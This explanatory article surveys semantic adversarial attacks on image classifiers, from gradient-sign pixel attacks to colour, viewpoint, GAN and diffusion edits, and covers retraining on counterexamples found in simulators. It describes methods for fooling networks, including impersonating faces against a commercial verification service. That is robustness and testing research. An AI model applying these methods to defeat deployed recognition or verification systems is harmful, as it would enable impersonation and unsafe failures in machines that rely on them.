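# Training neural networks on semantically altered inputs, and classifiers that report semantic attributes

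## Background: semantic changes, adversarial training and attribute outputs

A semantic change is a change to an input that a person can name, such as a car turning from red to blue, the camera moving to the left, or a face gaining a pair of glasses. Such changes can make a neural network misclassify a picture that people still recognise easily. Two lines of research use such nameable properties. In one, engineers train the network on the semantic changes that fool it. In the other, they build the network to report properties of the picture, such as "red" or "octagonal", together with its label. The computer scientists Tommaso Dreossi, Somesh Jha and Sanjit Seshia included versions of both ideas in a research programme they set out in 2018. Both ideas grew out of earlier work on much smaller changes to images.

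### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns one label from a fixed set. In a neural network, this function depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. The last layer usually turns the network's raw scores into one probability per label, and the network returns the label with the highest probability. A loss function measures the network's error on an example. The loss is low when the network gives the correct label a high probability, and it rises as that probability falls. $L(\theta, x, y)$ denotes the loss of a network with weights $\theta$ on an input $x$ whose correct label is $y$. Ordinary training adjusts $\theta$ step by step to minimize the average loss over a set of labelled examples.

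An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that the network errs although a person would still give the original label. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a fast recipe for making one. For every pixel value, compute whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, then move each value by the same tiny amount $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction:

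$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

They applied it to GoogLeNet, an image network, with an $\epsilon$ of .007, which matches the smallest step an 8-bit image file can store. The altered picture looks the same as the original. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the example, which the network labeled "panda" before the change and "gibbon" after.

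Such a small change can have a large effect because an image has many pixels. Suppose a unit in the network adds up $n$ inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and the average size of the weights is $m$. If every input changes by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum increases by $\epsilon m n$. This total grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$. Random noise of the same size does far less damage because its effects on the sum mostly cancel.

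Changes like this one are pixel perturbations, which are small changes to individual pixel values, usually with no meaning that a person could describe. Researchers limit their size with a norm, a measure of distance between images. The most common limit, $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, keeps the absolute value of every entry in the perturbation $\delta$ at or below $\epsilon$.

### Adversarial training

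The standard defence is to train on altered inputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this adversarial training as one problem nested inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here $S$ is the set of allowed changes and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over examples. The inner part looks for the allowed change that most increases the current network's loss, and the outer part looks for weights that keep this worst-case loss low. In practice, training alternates between the two. It starts from a random point within the allowed range around an image, takes several small steps that raise the loss, and moves the image back into the range whenever a step leaves it. It then updates the weights as usual, using the altered image with its original label. Because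 the worst-case changes depend on the weights, the search is repeated after each update.

Mądry and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as car, bird and ship. They allowed each pixel value to move by up to 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the network labels correctly, was 87.3%, about eight points below the 95.2% that the same network reaches with ordinary training. Robust accuracy, the share that it labels correctly after a stated attack of a stated strength, was 45.8% against a search of 20 steps. A network from 2023 did better on both measures, with 93.27% clean and 71.07% robust accuracy on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for such defences, according to rows copied into the web page *Initial Query*.

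Robust accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing which attack was used to measure it. The network that scored 45.8% against a 20-step attack scored 56.1% against the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues. The choice of network used to compute the altered images matters even more. With a seven-step attack, the score was 50.0% when the images were computed using the defended network itself, and 86.0% when they were computed using a copy that had gone through ordinary training only. A fair test therefore needs a new attack computed against the retrained network, rather than the examples that fooled the network before retraining. Even then, the score is an optimistic estimate because practical attacks only approximate the worst case (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*).

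Adversarial training can also fail because of the choice of training examples. When Mądry and colleagues trained with the one-step recipe at large $\epsilon$, the network overfitted to the narrow set of images that the recipe produces and had no robustness against the multi-step search.

Generalisation to new conditions is a separate property. It means accuracy on images from circumstances missing from the training set, such as fog or an unfamiliar camera, when nobody has chosen the images to cause errors. Goodfellow and colleagues distinguished ordinary data augmentation, which adds changes expected in the test set, such as sideways shifts, from adversarial training, which adds inputs that are unlikely to occur naturally but expose flaws in the network. Semantic changes can fit either description. For example, a blue car can appear on any road, but an attacker can also search for a car colour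 that causes the network to make an error.

### One image, two kinds of change

A CIFAR-10 photograph of a red car has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. A pixel perturbation may change each number independently by at most 8, and the result still looks like the same photograph. If the car is turned blue, a pure red pixel (255, 0, 0) becomes a pure blue one (0, 0, 255), so two of its three values change by 255, about 32 times that limit. The two pictures are far apart by the usual norm, but a person sees the same car in another colour, and a single number, the shift in hue, describes the whole change.

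Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, based an attack on this observation. They converted each image into hue, saturation (how colourful it is) and brightness, then shifted the hue of all pixels by one random amount and the saturation by another. They left the brightness unchanged because it carries most of the object's shape. If the network still gave its original label, they tried again, up to 1,000 times, allowing larger saturation shifts as they went. They tested the attack on VGG16, a standard image network, on the network of Mądry and colleagues, and on a VGG16 whose training also included random colour shifts.

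| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on colour-shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, ordinary training | 93.6% | 5.7% |
| Mądry and colleagues, trained against pixel perturbations | 87.3% | 8.4% |
| VGG16, also trained on colour shifts | 89.9% | 69.1% |

One random change of hue was enough to fool the ordinary network on more than 14% of the images. Training against pixel perturbations helped very little, as one would expect, because the allowed set $S$ in that training contained no large colour shifts. Training on colour shifts helped a great deal but lowered clean accuracy by 3.7 points. Those shifts were random, not the worst available, so strictly this was data augmentation and not adversarial training. Hosseini and Poovendran doubted that the third network had learned anything deeper about objects, and expected other semantic changes to fool it.

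A semantic adversarial example is an input, like the blue car, with a semantic change that makes the network misclassify it although a person would still give it the original label. It is harder to ensure that a person would keep the label after a semantic change than after a pixel perturbation. If no pixel value changes by more than a few units, the correct label almost certainly stays the same, but a semantic change can alter it. Hosseini and Poovendran relied on people's tendency to name objects by shape more than by colour, and on their own inspection of the altered pictures. That seems reasonable for cars and ships, but it would fail for a traffic light, whose meaning depends on its colour.

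The nested formula also covers semantic changes if $T_s(x)$ replaces $x+\delta$ and the inner search runs over $s$. Here $T_s(x)$ is the image after a semantic change with settings $s$, such as a hue shift or a camera angle. An input's semantic feature space is the set of adjustable descriptions it comes from, such as pose, colour and lighting. This space usually has far fewer dimensions than the pixel space, but searching it requires a way to produce the image for each description.

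### What a network that reports attributes returns

An attribute is a human-named property of an input that a model can report. For each image, a network that reports attributes returns a class label and a score for each attribute on a fixed list. Given an image of a stop sign, it might return the label "stop sign", high scores for "red" and "octagonal", and a low score for "triangular".

Semantic changes often alter the same properties that attribute outputs report. For example, repainting a stop sign another color is a semantic change, and a correct network would then lower its score for "red" and leave its score for "octagonal" unchanged.

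### The programme of Dreossi, Jha and Seshia

Most of this early research studied classifiers in isolation. In *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018) objected that classifiers are increasingly used in machines such as cars and aircraft, where some errors are harmless and others cause collisions. They called for more attention to semantics at four points.

They argued that an analyst should search a "semantic modification space" of changes that could arise in the application, rather than arbitrary pixel perturbations. For a driving camera, these changes include the position of another vehicle or the brightness of the scene. This space is much smaller. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels can take $256^{1000 \times 600 \times 3}$ different values, whereas one of their searches varied only a car's distance, its sideways position and the brightness of the picture.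 They thought pixel perturbations were worth considering where security is the concern, but that semantic changes should have priority.

They next discussed system-level specifications, which are formal statements of what the whole machine must do. Their example was an automatic braking system that must always keep more than two metres between the car and an obstacle. The system still meets this requirement if the classifier misses a vehicle far down the road, but may not if it misses one just ahead. To find out where errors matter, they proposed analysing the system twice, first assuming that the classifier is always right and then assuming that it is always wrong. Only the situations that are safe under the first assumption and unsafe under the second need a closer search for mistakes.

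In semantic training, engineers then retrain the network on these failures or build the specification into the training process. The paper tests this on a simulated braking system and calls the results preliminary.

Dreossi and colleagues' remaining proposal was that a network should output more than a label, so that the rest of the system can evaluate the answer before acting on it. They mainly meant confidence levels, but added that any explanations or "auxiliary information" accompanying the label could help in design and analysis.

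Seshia, Jha and Dreossi later revised the paper for the journal *IEEE Design and Test* under the same title. They kept the list's items on the modification space and the specifications, but split semantic training into two items, one on loss functions that incorporate system requirements and one on adding failures to the training data. They dropped the separate item on confidence, although in the introduction they still promised "additional semantic information" beside the label.

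The revision also defined an adversarial input broadly enough to cover both kinds of change. The altered input must belong to an allowed set, lie within a stated distance of the original, and change the network's behaviour by at least a stated amount. For a pixel perturbation, the distance is measured with a norm. For the colour attack of Hosseini and Poovendran, the allowed set contains images with unchanged brightness, and the size of the saturation shift can serve as the distance.

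Seshia and colleagues also argued that if certain adversarial inputs never make the system fail, making the network robust to them wastes resources, which matters most in small embedded devices. This argument is only as sound as the specification and the model of the environment, because a hazard that neither covers would look like a harmless error. They acknowledged that much work remained, including better languages for describing scenes, faster ways of searching them and formal specifications for learned components.

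The proposal about outputs was the least developed. In their experiments on it, Dreossi and colleagues used only confidence levels, adjusting a training loss (the hinge loss) to penalise confident mistakes. A person can look at the picture to check an attribute, such as whether the sign has eight sides, but not to check a confidence level, which is a number about the label. Other researchers developed attribute outputs, including in the concept bottleneck model, which computes its label from predicted attributes alone.

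The programme raises two questions. The first is whether a network trained on semantic changes resists only the changes used in training or others as well, and how much clean accuracy it loses. The second is whether anyone can rely on the attributes that a network reports, either as a true description of the picture or as protection against a wrong label.

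## How semantic changes that fool a classifier are found

A search for a damaging semantic change involves a description of the scene, a generator that turns the description into an image, and the classifier under attack. The description is a list of numbers $\theta$, such as the camera angle, the brightness of the light and the hue of a car. (In the training formulas above, $\theta$ stood for the network's weights. Here the weights stay fixed and the attacker changes only the description.) The generator $R$ can be a graphics program, an image-editing network or a simple formula. It produces the image $R(\theta)$, and the classifier $F$ gives this image a label. Jain, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering*, a paper that Jha and Seshia co-wrote, posed the search as an optimisation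 problem:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \nu(\pi) \quad \text{such that} \quad F(R(\theta+\pi)) \neq F(R(\theta))$$

The goal is to find the smallest change $\pi$ to the description, measured by $\nu$, that makes the classifier return a different label. The formula does not require that a person would still give the image its old label.

### From a pixel attack to a semantic attack

A pixel attack follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Jain and colleagues convert such an attack into a semantic one with three substitutions: $\pi$ replaces the pixel change $\delta$, $\theta+\pi$ replaces $x+\delta$, and the chain rule of calculus supplies the gradient with respect to the description. This requires a differentiable generator, meaning one for which we can compute how fast every pixel value changes as each number in the description changes. These rates form a table $J$, the Jacobian, with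 one row per pixel value and one column per number in $\theta$. The gradient is then

$$\nabla_\theta L = J^\top \nabla_x L$$

Each entry adds up, over all pixels, the rate at which the parameter changes the pixel times the rate at which the pixel changes the loss. The one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues becomes

$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(J^\top \nabla_x L\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size.

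For example, suppose the image has two pixels and the description has two numbers, with $R(\theta) = (\theta_1+\theta_2,\; \theta_1-\theta_2)$. The classifier computes the score $2x_1 - x_2$ and returns the correct label as long as the score is positive. At $\theta = (1, 0)$, the image is $(1, 1)$ and the score is 1. The gradient of the score with respect to the pixels is $(2, -1)$. Raising $\theta_1$ raises both pixels equally, so its entry in the gradient with respect to $\theta$ is $2 - 1 = 1$. Raising $\theta_2$ raises the first pixel and lowers the second by the same amount, so its entry is $2 + 1 = 3$.

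The attacker wants a lower score and both entries of the gradient $(1, 3)$ are positive, so the signed step subtracts $\alpha$ from each parameter. The description becomes $(1-\alpha,\; -\alpha)$, the image becomes $(1-2\alpha,\; 1)$, and the score becomes $1 - 4\alpha$. The label flips once $\alpha$ exceeds 0.25, when the first pixel has fallen by 0.5. A signed step on the pixels themselves would give a score of $1 - 3\epsilon$ and flip the label after moving each pixel by only a third.

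One step gives an exact answer in the toy case because everything is linear. Real generators and networks are nonlinear, so attackers take several small steps and recompute the gradient after each. They may also need to move the description back into a permitted range, for instance to keep a car on the road. The description restricts attackers far more than in the toy case, because a few numbers control many thousands of pixel values and most pixel perturbations match no setting of those numbers.

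### Fixed transformations

The simplest generator is a formula applied to an existing photograph. In Hosseini and Poovendran's colour attack, which cut an ordinary network's accuracy to 5.7%, the description is two numbers, the shifts in hue and saturation. Hue is circular, so values that pass 1 wrap around to 0, while the attack cuts off saturation at 0 and 1. The attack shifts all pixels by the same amounts because separate random shifts for each pixel would cover the picture in visible noise. It tries small saturation shifts first because large ones turn the picture grey or garish.

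Hosseini and Poovendran also tried to make the classifier assign particular wrong labels. They succeeded in 35.4% of attempts, so an average image could be altered to get more than three of the nine other labels.

Rotation is another fixed transformation. Logan Engstrom and colleagues proposed an attack that tries a grid of rotations and sideways shifts. Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues, in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, ran it on a network that classifies photographs of faces as male or female, and accuracy fell from 99.7% to 41%. Rotated pictures have black corners and leaning objects, which Hosseini and Poovendran thought could look unnatural. A fixed formula also changes the whole picture, so it cannot recolor a car without recoloring the sky.

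### Differentiable renderers

A renderer computes a picture from a three-dimensional model, so an attacker can change the viewpoint, the object's shape or the lighting separately. In *Towards Analyzing Semantic Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Hamdi and Ghanem (2019) turned the camera around a model of a teapot. A small change of angle cut the probability of "teapot" from 100% to almost 0% in InceptionV3, a standard image network. People in their laboratory recognised the teapot from every side. When Hamdi and Ghanem also varied the camera's height, they found small ranges of camera positions where the network failed, surrounded by positions where it was very confident. A test at a few chosen angles could easily miss these failures.

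Jain and colleagues used gradient steps on viewpoint and shape to cut VGG16's accuracy across a whole test set from 98.6% to 48.5%.

Renderers need a model of the object, which most photographs lack. A program can estimate the three-dimensional description from a photograph, change it and re-render the scene, but this adds artefacts even when the description stays the same. Jain and colleagues therefore trained their object detector on re-rendered pictures before attacking it, so that the artefacts alone would not make it fail. Changing the description in large steps also produces unrealistic images, so the team chose a separate step size for each parameter after three people had inspected the results.

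### Generative models with attribute controls

Joshi and colleagues replaced the renderer with networks that edit faces. One of these, a Fader Network, has an encoder that compresses a face into a code and a decoder that rebuilds the face from the code and a separate number for an attribute, such as eyeglasses. During training, another network is trained to predict the attribute from the code, and the encoder is trained to make that prediction fail. The decoder must then get the attribute from the separate number, which works like a slider. The attack applies the chain rule through the decoder to find how to change this number, and adjusts it until the classifier makes a mistake.

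They attacked the male/female classifier with 500 test faces. Changing only the shape of the nose left an accuracy of 14%, and changing age, chubbiness and paleness together left 1%. More sliders generally gave a stronger attack, and a simplified case suggests why. Suppose the inputs come from two overlapping Gaussian clouds, the classifier is linear, and an attacker can shift each input along only $k$ directions without moving any coordinate by more than $\epsilon$. Joshi and colleagues proved that the share of inputs this attacker can get misclassified is at most

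$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(m - k\,c\,\epsilon)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

as long as $m \ge k\,c\,\epsilon$. Here $m$ measures how well the classifier separates the centres of the clouds, $\sigma$ is their spread, and $c$ depends on the classifier and the permitted directions. With $c$ fixed, the guarantee weakens as $k$ grows. This is only a ceiling on the damage, but accuracy also fell with rising $k$ when they attacked a small network on synthetic data.

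The sliders are imperfect because attributes are hard to separate. Training one Fader Network on several attributes was difficult, so Joshi and colleagues also chained together networks trained on one attribute each. Some edited faces had severe artefacts, and the classifier still labelled many of these correctly.

In *SemanticAdv*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2019) attempted the harder task of attacking face verification, which decides whether two photographs show the same person. They tried to make one person's face pass for a chosen other person's. Their generator, StarGAN, could add or remove 17 attributes, mostly expressions and hair colours. They first used a single number to set the blend between the old and new attribute values, which succeeded for 0.08% of faces.

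They then blended the generator's internal representations of the original face and the edited face:

$$x^* = G_{\text{dec}}\big(\beta \odot G_{\text{enc}}(x, c) + (1-\beta) \odot G_{\text{enc}}(x, c^{\text{new}})\big)$$

Here $G_{\text{enc}}$ and $G_{\text{dec}}$ are the two halves of the generator, $c$ and $c^{\text{new}}$ are the old and new attributes, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The attacker chooses a separate weight in $\beta$ for every position and channel of the representation, with a penalty on abrupt changes between neighbouring positions. With these weights, the success rate rose to 100%. Pictures computed against the attacker's own network also fooled Face++, a commercial verification service, in 67.7% of cases, compared with 37.2% for a standard pixel attack.

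The jump from 0.08% to 100% makes it doubtful that changes in hair colour or eyeglasses cause these failures. Such an edit almost never worked alone. The attack succeeded once it could also adjust the many weights in $\beta$, and people have no name for a particular pattern of those weights. *SemanticAdv* is therefore good evidence that plausible-looking edits can defeat face verification, but weaker evidence that changing an attribute can.

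### Colour, texture and diffusion models

Some attacks change the colours or textures of parts of a photograph, as in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Anand Bhattad and colleagues, 2020). *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) describes another method, which recolours areas that look natural in many colours, such as a background wall, and avoids areas that don't, such as skin or sky. Changing texture is riskier than changing colour because texture can decide the label, as with a zebra, which is close to a horse without its stripes.

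Newer work mostly uses diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. They generate a picture by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps, usually guided by a text prompt. They can change material, weather or artistic style, which the face-editing networks could not control. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, describes several attacks that use diffusion models. AdvDiff steers the image towards a wrong label while the model removes the noise. Another method runs an ordinary pixel attack and, after each step, uses the diffusion model to pull the picture back towards natural images. A third, the only one of these that searches over changes a person could name, adjusts several semantic attributes inside the model's internal representation.

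Semantic edits can lower a network's accuracy even when nobody has optimised them to do so. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*, used a diffusion model to edit photographs and tested 13 segmentation networks, which label every pixel of a picture. Their score measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones, and 100 is perfect. On one of their two datasets, the average score was 84.4 on the original photographs and 83.2 when the diffusion model regenerated them without an edit. The second figure is a control that separates the effect of an edit from the effect of the diffusion model's own artefacts.

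| Edit | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (regenerated only) | 83.2 |
| Colour | 80.5 |
| Weather | 79.6 |
| Style | 76.2 |
| Material | 60.0 |

Part of the drop for material may come from the labels, because the edits included metal, wood and stone, and a stone horse should arguably be labeled a statue.

A diffusion edit to an object, such as a change of colour, can also slightly alter its surroundings, a problem that Yin and colleagues call "edits leakage". They reduced it by confining the edit to a mask of the object and restoring the original content outside the mask at every step. Their night scenes were less realistic than those of an older method, and they attributed this to diffusion models' weak control of brightness.

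### Gradient search and sampling

An attacker can also do without gradients, try many descriptions and keep the worst. Joshi and colleagues compared their gradient search with the worst of ten random edits per face:

| Generator and attributes | Accuracy after gradient search | Accuracy after worst of ten random edits |
|---|---|---|
| Fader Network: eyeglasses | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Fader Network: age | 35.0% | 96.0% |
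| Fader Network: nose shape | 14.0% | 90.0% |
| Fader Network: age, chubbiness, pale skin | 1.0% | 81.0% |
| Three chained Fader Networks: eyeglasses, age, nose shape | 18.0% | 55.6% |
| AttGAN, five attributes | 70.4% | 32.8% |
| AttGAN, six attributes | 39.4% | 40.4% |

With the Fader Networks, gradient search lowered the classifier's accuracy clearly more than random edits did. With AttGAN, a second face editor, random edits lowered it far more in one test and about as much in the other. The gradient attack with five attributes left the classifier more than twice as accurate as ten random edits did, so running that attack alone would have overstated the classifier's robustness. A gradient search follows the slope from its starting point and can get stuck where no small change helps, which may have happened here.

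Low-discrepancy sampling spreads trial points evenly, without the clusters and gaps of random draws. Jain and colleagues used one such scheme, Halton sampling, to choose five camera angles per object. Sampling over a wide range of angles cut VGG16's accuracy to 27.4%, compared with 48.5% for their best gradient attack, but over a narrow range accuracy was 75.7%. The permitted range thus mattered at least as much as the search method. They call sampling inefficient because it needs five trials for each useful image. However, their gradient attacks also took five steps, each with its own rendering and gradient computation, so these attacks don't clearly save computation.

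Sampling becomes impractical as the number of parameters grows. Hamdi and Ghanem point out that covering $n$ parameters with $N$ values each takes $N^n$ renderings. At ten values each, two angles need 100 images and six parameters need a million. A gradient computation gives the slope for all six parameters at once.

Evolutionary search is a fallback for generators that provide no gradients. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) starts from the vector of numbers that a generative model turns into an image, and creates a population of slightly different copies. Each copy's rating is the classifier's probability for the intended class minus its highest probability for any other class, so a negative rating means an error. The search keeps the copies with the lowest ratings, cuts pairs of them at a random point, joins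 the pieces and adds random noise. It doubles the noise whenever the lowest rating stops falling. The vector's entries have no names, so a person has to look at the resulting image to find out what changed.

### Whether the correct label survives

A small $\epsilon$ keeps a pixel attack from changing the correct label, but the function $\nu$ in the semantic formula does not offer the same protection. A description mixes angles, distances and colours, which share no unit, and Jain and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether a single function can measure distance across them. A suitable measure would also have to approximate human perception. Even for a single parameter, the safe amount of change depends on the object, since a 180-degree rotation leaves a ball unchanged but turns a 6 into a 9.

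The search favours images that no longer match their original label, because it looks for cases where the classifier disagrees with that label. If a generator produces one such image in a hundred, a thorough search will tend to find it. The problem should grow as classifiers improve, because they make fewer real errors. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) summarises an earlier human study by Riccio and Tonella that fits this expectation. In that study, inputs that caused failures were more likely to be invalid when the system under test was good than when it was poor.

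*Adv-TGD* (2026) presents a method for impersonating faces and extends it to ordinary objects. To make a network label a picture of something else as a golden retriever, the attacker gives a diffusion model the prompt "A photo of a Golden Retriever", and the model adds features of that class to the picture. A weak edit makes the network's label wrong, but because the prompt names the target class, a strong edit produces a picture that does show a retriever, so the label is correct.

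Fazlija and colleagues wrote the missing condition into a definition. Let $h(x)$ be the label that people most often give to image $x$. For an image $x$ that the classifier labels correctly and an altered version $x'$, they require

$$h(x') = h(x) \quad\text{and}\quad F(x') \neq h(x')$$

The label people most often give an image must stay the same after the alteration, and the classifier must give a different one. People must also not rate altered images as noticeably more modified than real ones. A semantic adversarial example doesn't have to meet this last condition, since a blue car may look edited and still be a car.

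They tested that further condition on 346 people, whom they first screened for colour blindness because many attacks alter colours. Three colour attacks and three diffusion attacks all failed it. An attacker who needs to go unnoticed would therefore have trouble using these methods. The result doesn't show how many of the images no longer matched their original label.

Other human checks are also narrower than they may seem. Qiu and colleagues asked 77 people which images looked reasonable. People chose the *SemanticAdv* images in 39% of trials and those of a pixel attack in 30%. Qiu and colleagues describe 39% as close to the 50% expected from random guessing, but their stated margin of about two points rules out 50%. Their question was also about how the images looked, whereas the attack depends on whose face people see in them. Neither Hosseini and Poovendran nor Joshi and colleagues measured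 image quality, as Fazlija and colleagues note. That omission matters for the male/female classifier, because the AttGAN attack could add a moustache.

Some studies had people check whether the images still matched their labels. Jain and colleagues report that people named the object correctly in 98% of cases. Maryam and colleagues had 364 people judge generated images. They distinguish invalid images, which show nothing in the intended domain, from valid images that show the wrong class, such as a clear handwritten digit that is no longer a 9. Older and smaller generators did well enough on simple digits, but on complex photographs diffusion models produced up to 80% more images that were valid and kept their label.

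Human judgements are slow and expensive, so many researchers compute the distance between images automatically. LPIPS compares a neural network's internal responses to two images, and MS-SSIM compares the images' local structure at several scales. When a diffusion model creates a picture from text alone, there is no original to compare it with, so *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025) measures its distance from a non-adversarial picture, called an exemplar.

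These distances measure how much two pictures resemble each other, which is a poor guide to whether they share a label. A repainted car is still a car, even though much of the picture has changed, but a few strokes that close the gaps in a handwritten 3 turn it into an 8. Fazlija and colleagues also cite evidence that the standard measures predict human perception poorly. They tried GPT-4o, a language model that accepts images, as a cheaper first screen, and it consistently flagged the altered pictures from four of the six attacks.

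Rendered images have more reliable labels, because the program is told which object to draw, though a bus seen from directly below may still be unrecognisable to a person. For edited photographs, Yin and colleagues first discarded images that matched the edited text poorly. They then ignored any pixel where a reference network's loss was more than twice, or less than half, its average for that class on real photographs. Edits that cause the network to fail also raise its loss, so this second filter can also remove genuine failures, and they kept the threshold loose to limit this. They still sorted the remaining images by hand.

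## Retraining on failures found in a simulator or renderer

Once a search has found images that fool a network, engineers can add them to the training set with their correct labels and retrain the network. A renderer is useful here because it supplies reliable labels. It is harder to show that the network has improved, because it can handle the old failures well and still fail on new ones.

### The loop of counterexample-guided data augmentation

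Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, built such a loop for SqueezeDet, a network that finds cars in road pictures and draws a box around each. They call a generated picture that the network gets wrong a counterexample. The loop has six steps:

1. Engineers define a modification space, which contains every scene that the generator can produce. This one had 14 dimensions, covering the road background, the cars and their positions, and the picture's brightness, sharpness, contrast and colour.
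2. A sampler picks one point in the space.
3. The generator pastes cars onto the background at the right scale for their distance, and records the true box around each.
4. The detector processes the picture. Precision is the share of its boxes that match a real car, and recall is the share of real cars that get a matching box. The picture counts as a counterexample if either falls below 0.75.
5. The program adds each counterexample to an augmentation set and records its settings in an error table, which can steer the sampler towards similar scenes.
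6. When the augmentation set is large enough, the engineers add it to the training data, retrain the detector and, if they wish, start again.

Unlike in adversarial training, the network stays fixed during each search.

Dreossi and colleagues first trained the detector on 1,500 random pictures from the generator. Its precision and recall were both above 98% on 750 other random pictures. They then collected 1,500 counterexamples with each of four samplers, added half to the training set and kept half for testing. For comparison, they tried ordinary augmentation by cropping, flipping and blurring half of the original pictures. The results below are for a test set that mixes counterexamples from all four samplers.

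| Augmentation | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 76.3% |
| Ordinary (crops, flips, blur) | 69.9% | 81.4% |
| Counterexamples, uniform random sampling | 77.0% | 88.2% |
| Counterexamples, random but at least a set distance apart | 76.7% | 88.2% |
| Counterexamples, Halton sampling | 79.8% | 88.3% |
| Counterexamples, cross-entropy sampling | 78.4% | 78.7% |

Cross-entropy sampling shifts its random draws towards regions that have already produced failures. It improved precision about as much as the other samplers did, but improved recall much less. Dreossi and colleagues attribute Halton sampling's slight lead to the greater variety of its images.

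Counterexamples clearly helped more than ordinary augmentation, but the comparison doesn't fully explain why. The detectors retrained on counterexamples saw 750 newly generated scenes, while ordinary augmentation only altered existing ones. A third group, trained on 750 new scenes picked at random, would show how much of the gain came from choosing failures. The test set also consists entirely of pictures that the original detector got wrong, so almost any differently trained detector would probably do better than the original on it.

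Dreossi and colleagues then repeated the loop, using uniform random sampling. The best detector from the first round had 82.0% precision on the held-out counterexamples from that round, but the next search still found a set on which it had only 59.2%. A low score is expected on such a set, because it contains only failures. The search time is more informative, rising from about 6 hours in the first round to 14 in the second and 26 in the third. The team stopped the fourth search after more than 50 hours. They treat this growing difficulty as an informal measure of assurance, but it applies only to random search. An attacker who follows gradients may still find failures quickly.

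Retraining did not reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures, and most of the retrained detectors scored above 99% on them. Precision on the first-round counterexamples improved less steadily. It was 86.5% for the best second-round detector but between 71.1% and 83.8% for the four third-round detectors, even though the earlier counterexamples were still in the training set.

### Error tables and VerifAI

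An error table has one row per counterexample and one column per scene feature, such as car model, background or brightness. For features without a natural order, the analysis counts how often combinations recur. Among 500 counterexamples, 13 showed a white car from behind on a forest road, with the other cars facing the camera. In a separate analysis, the most frequent car models were a white Porsche, a yellow Corvette and a light green Fiat, and the most frequent backgrounds were detailed, such as an indoor car park.

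Dreossi and colleagues narrowed the sampler to the scenes that this analysis picked out. In 10,000 tries it produced 329 counterexamples, compared with 103 for uniform random sampling and 287 for Halton sampling. Retraining on 250 of these counterexamples gave 76.6% precision and 88.1% recall on the mixed test set, about the same as retraining on 750 randomly sampled ones. The narrowed sampler therefore greatly reduced the number of training images needed, but it took only slightly fewer tries than Halton sampling to find each counterexample.

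For ordered features such as brightness, they used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the counterexamples are most spread out. Their interpretation of the result is inconsistent. They first explain that a large value for a feature means the detector fails regardless of that feature's setting. They then find large values for brightness, contrast and one car's sideways position, and conclude that the detector is sensitive to these features. The first reading makes more sense, since failures spread over all brightness levels suggest that brightness is not the cause. Settling this would require comparing the failures with pictures that the detector got right.

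*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) combines the sampler, the error table and the retraining step in a general toolkit. The toolkit can test a whole machine in a simulator as well as a network alone. A monitor scores each simulated run against a formal requirement, such as a minimum distance from obstacles, and some samplers use the scores to choose the next scene. In one test, a simulated car had to change lanes before it reached some traffic cones and a broken-down vehicle. The search showed that the network missed the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange, so the car changed lanes too late and crashed.

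A network retrained on individual failures may just memorise them. *Scenic* (2018) introduces a language for describing random scenes, which VerifAI also uses, and shows how to widen one failure into a class of scenes. The experiment started from one misclassified picture of a car. One program varied the car's model and colour, another moved the whole view so that the background changed, and a third added small random changes to position, heading and colour. Tests on 150 pictures from each program showed which features mattered to the failure. Replacing 10% of the training set with pictures from a broader scenario then improved the network's performance.

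### Old and fresh attacks on rendered objects

Jain and colleagues tested retraining with gradient attacks instead of sampling. They rendered 12,843 training images and 3,670 test images from ShapeNet, a library of three-dimensional models. The objects belonged to 12 classes, such as airplane, bench, bus and car. The researchers retrained the last layer of VGG16 and ResNet-50, two networks already trained on ordinary photographs, for the new classes.

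Three attacks then changed the camera angle and the positions of the points that make up the object's surface, using gradients computed through the renderer. Semantic iterative FGSM repeats the signed gradient step of Goodfellow and colleagues. Semantic GD takes steps proportional to the gradient and keeps the description within fixed bounds. Semantic CW adapts Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's attack, which trades off the size of the change against the classifier's scores. Changing the camera angle caused most of the drop in accuracy. With semantic CW, VGG16's accuracy was 89.2% when only the surface changed, 54.3% when only the angle changed, and 48.5% when both did. Changing the lighting had no effect.

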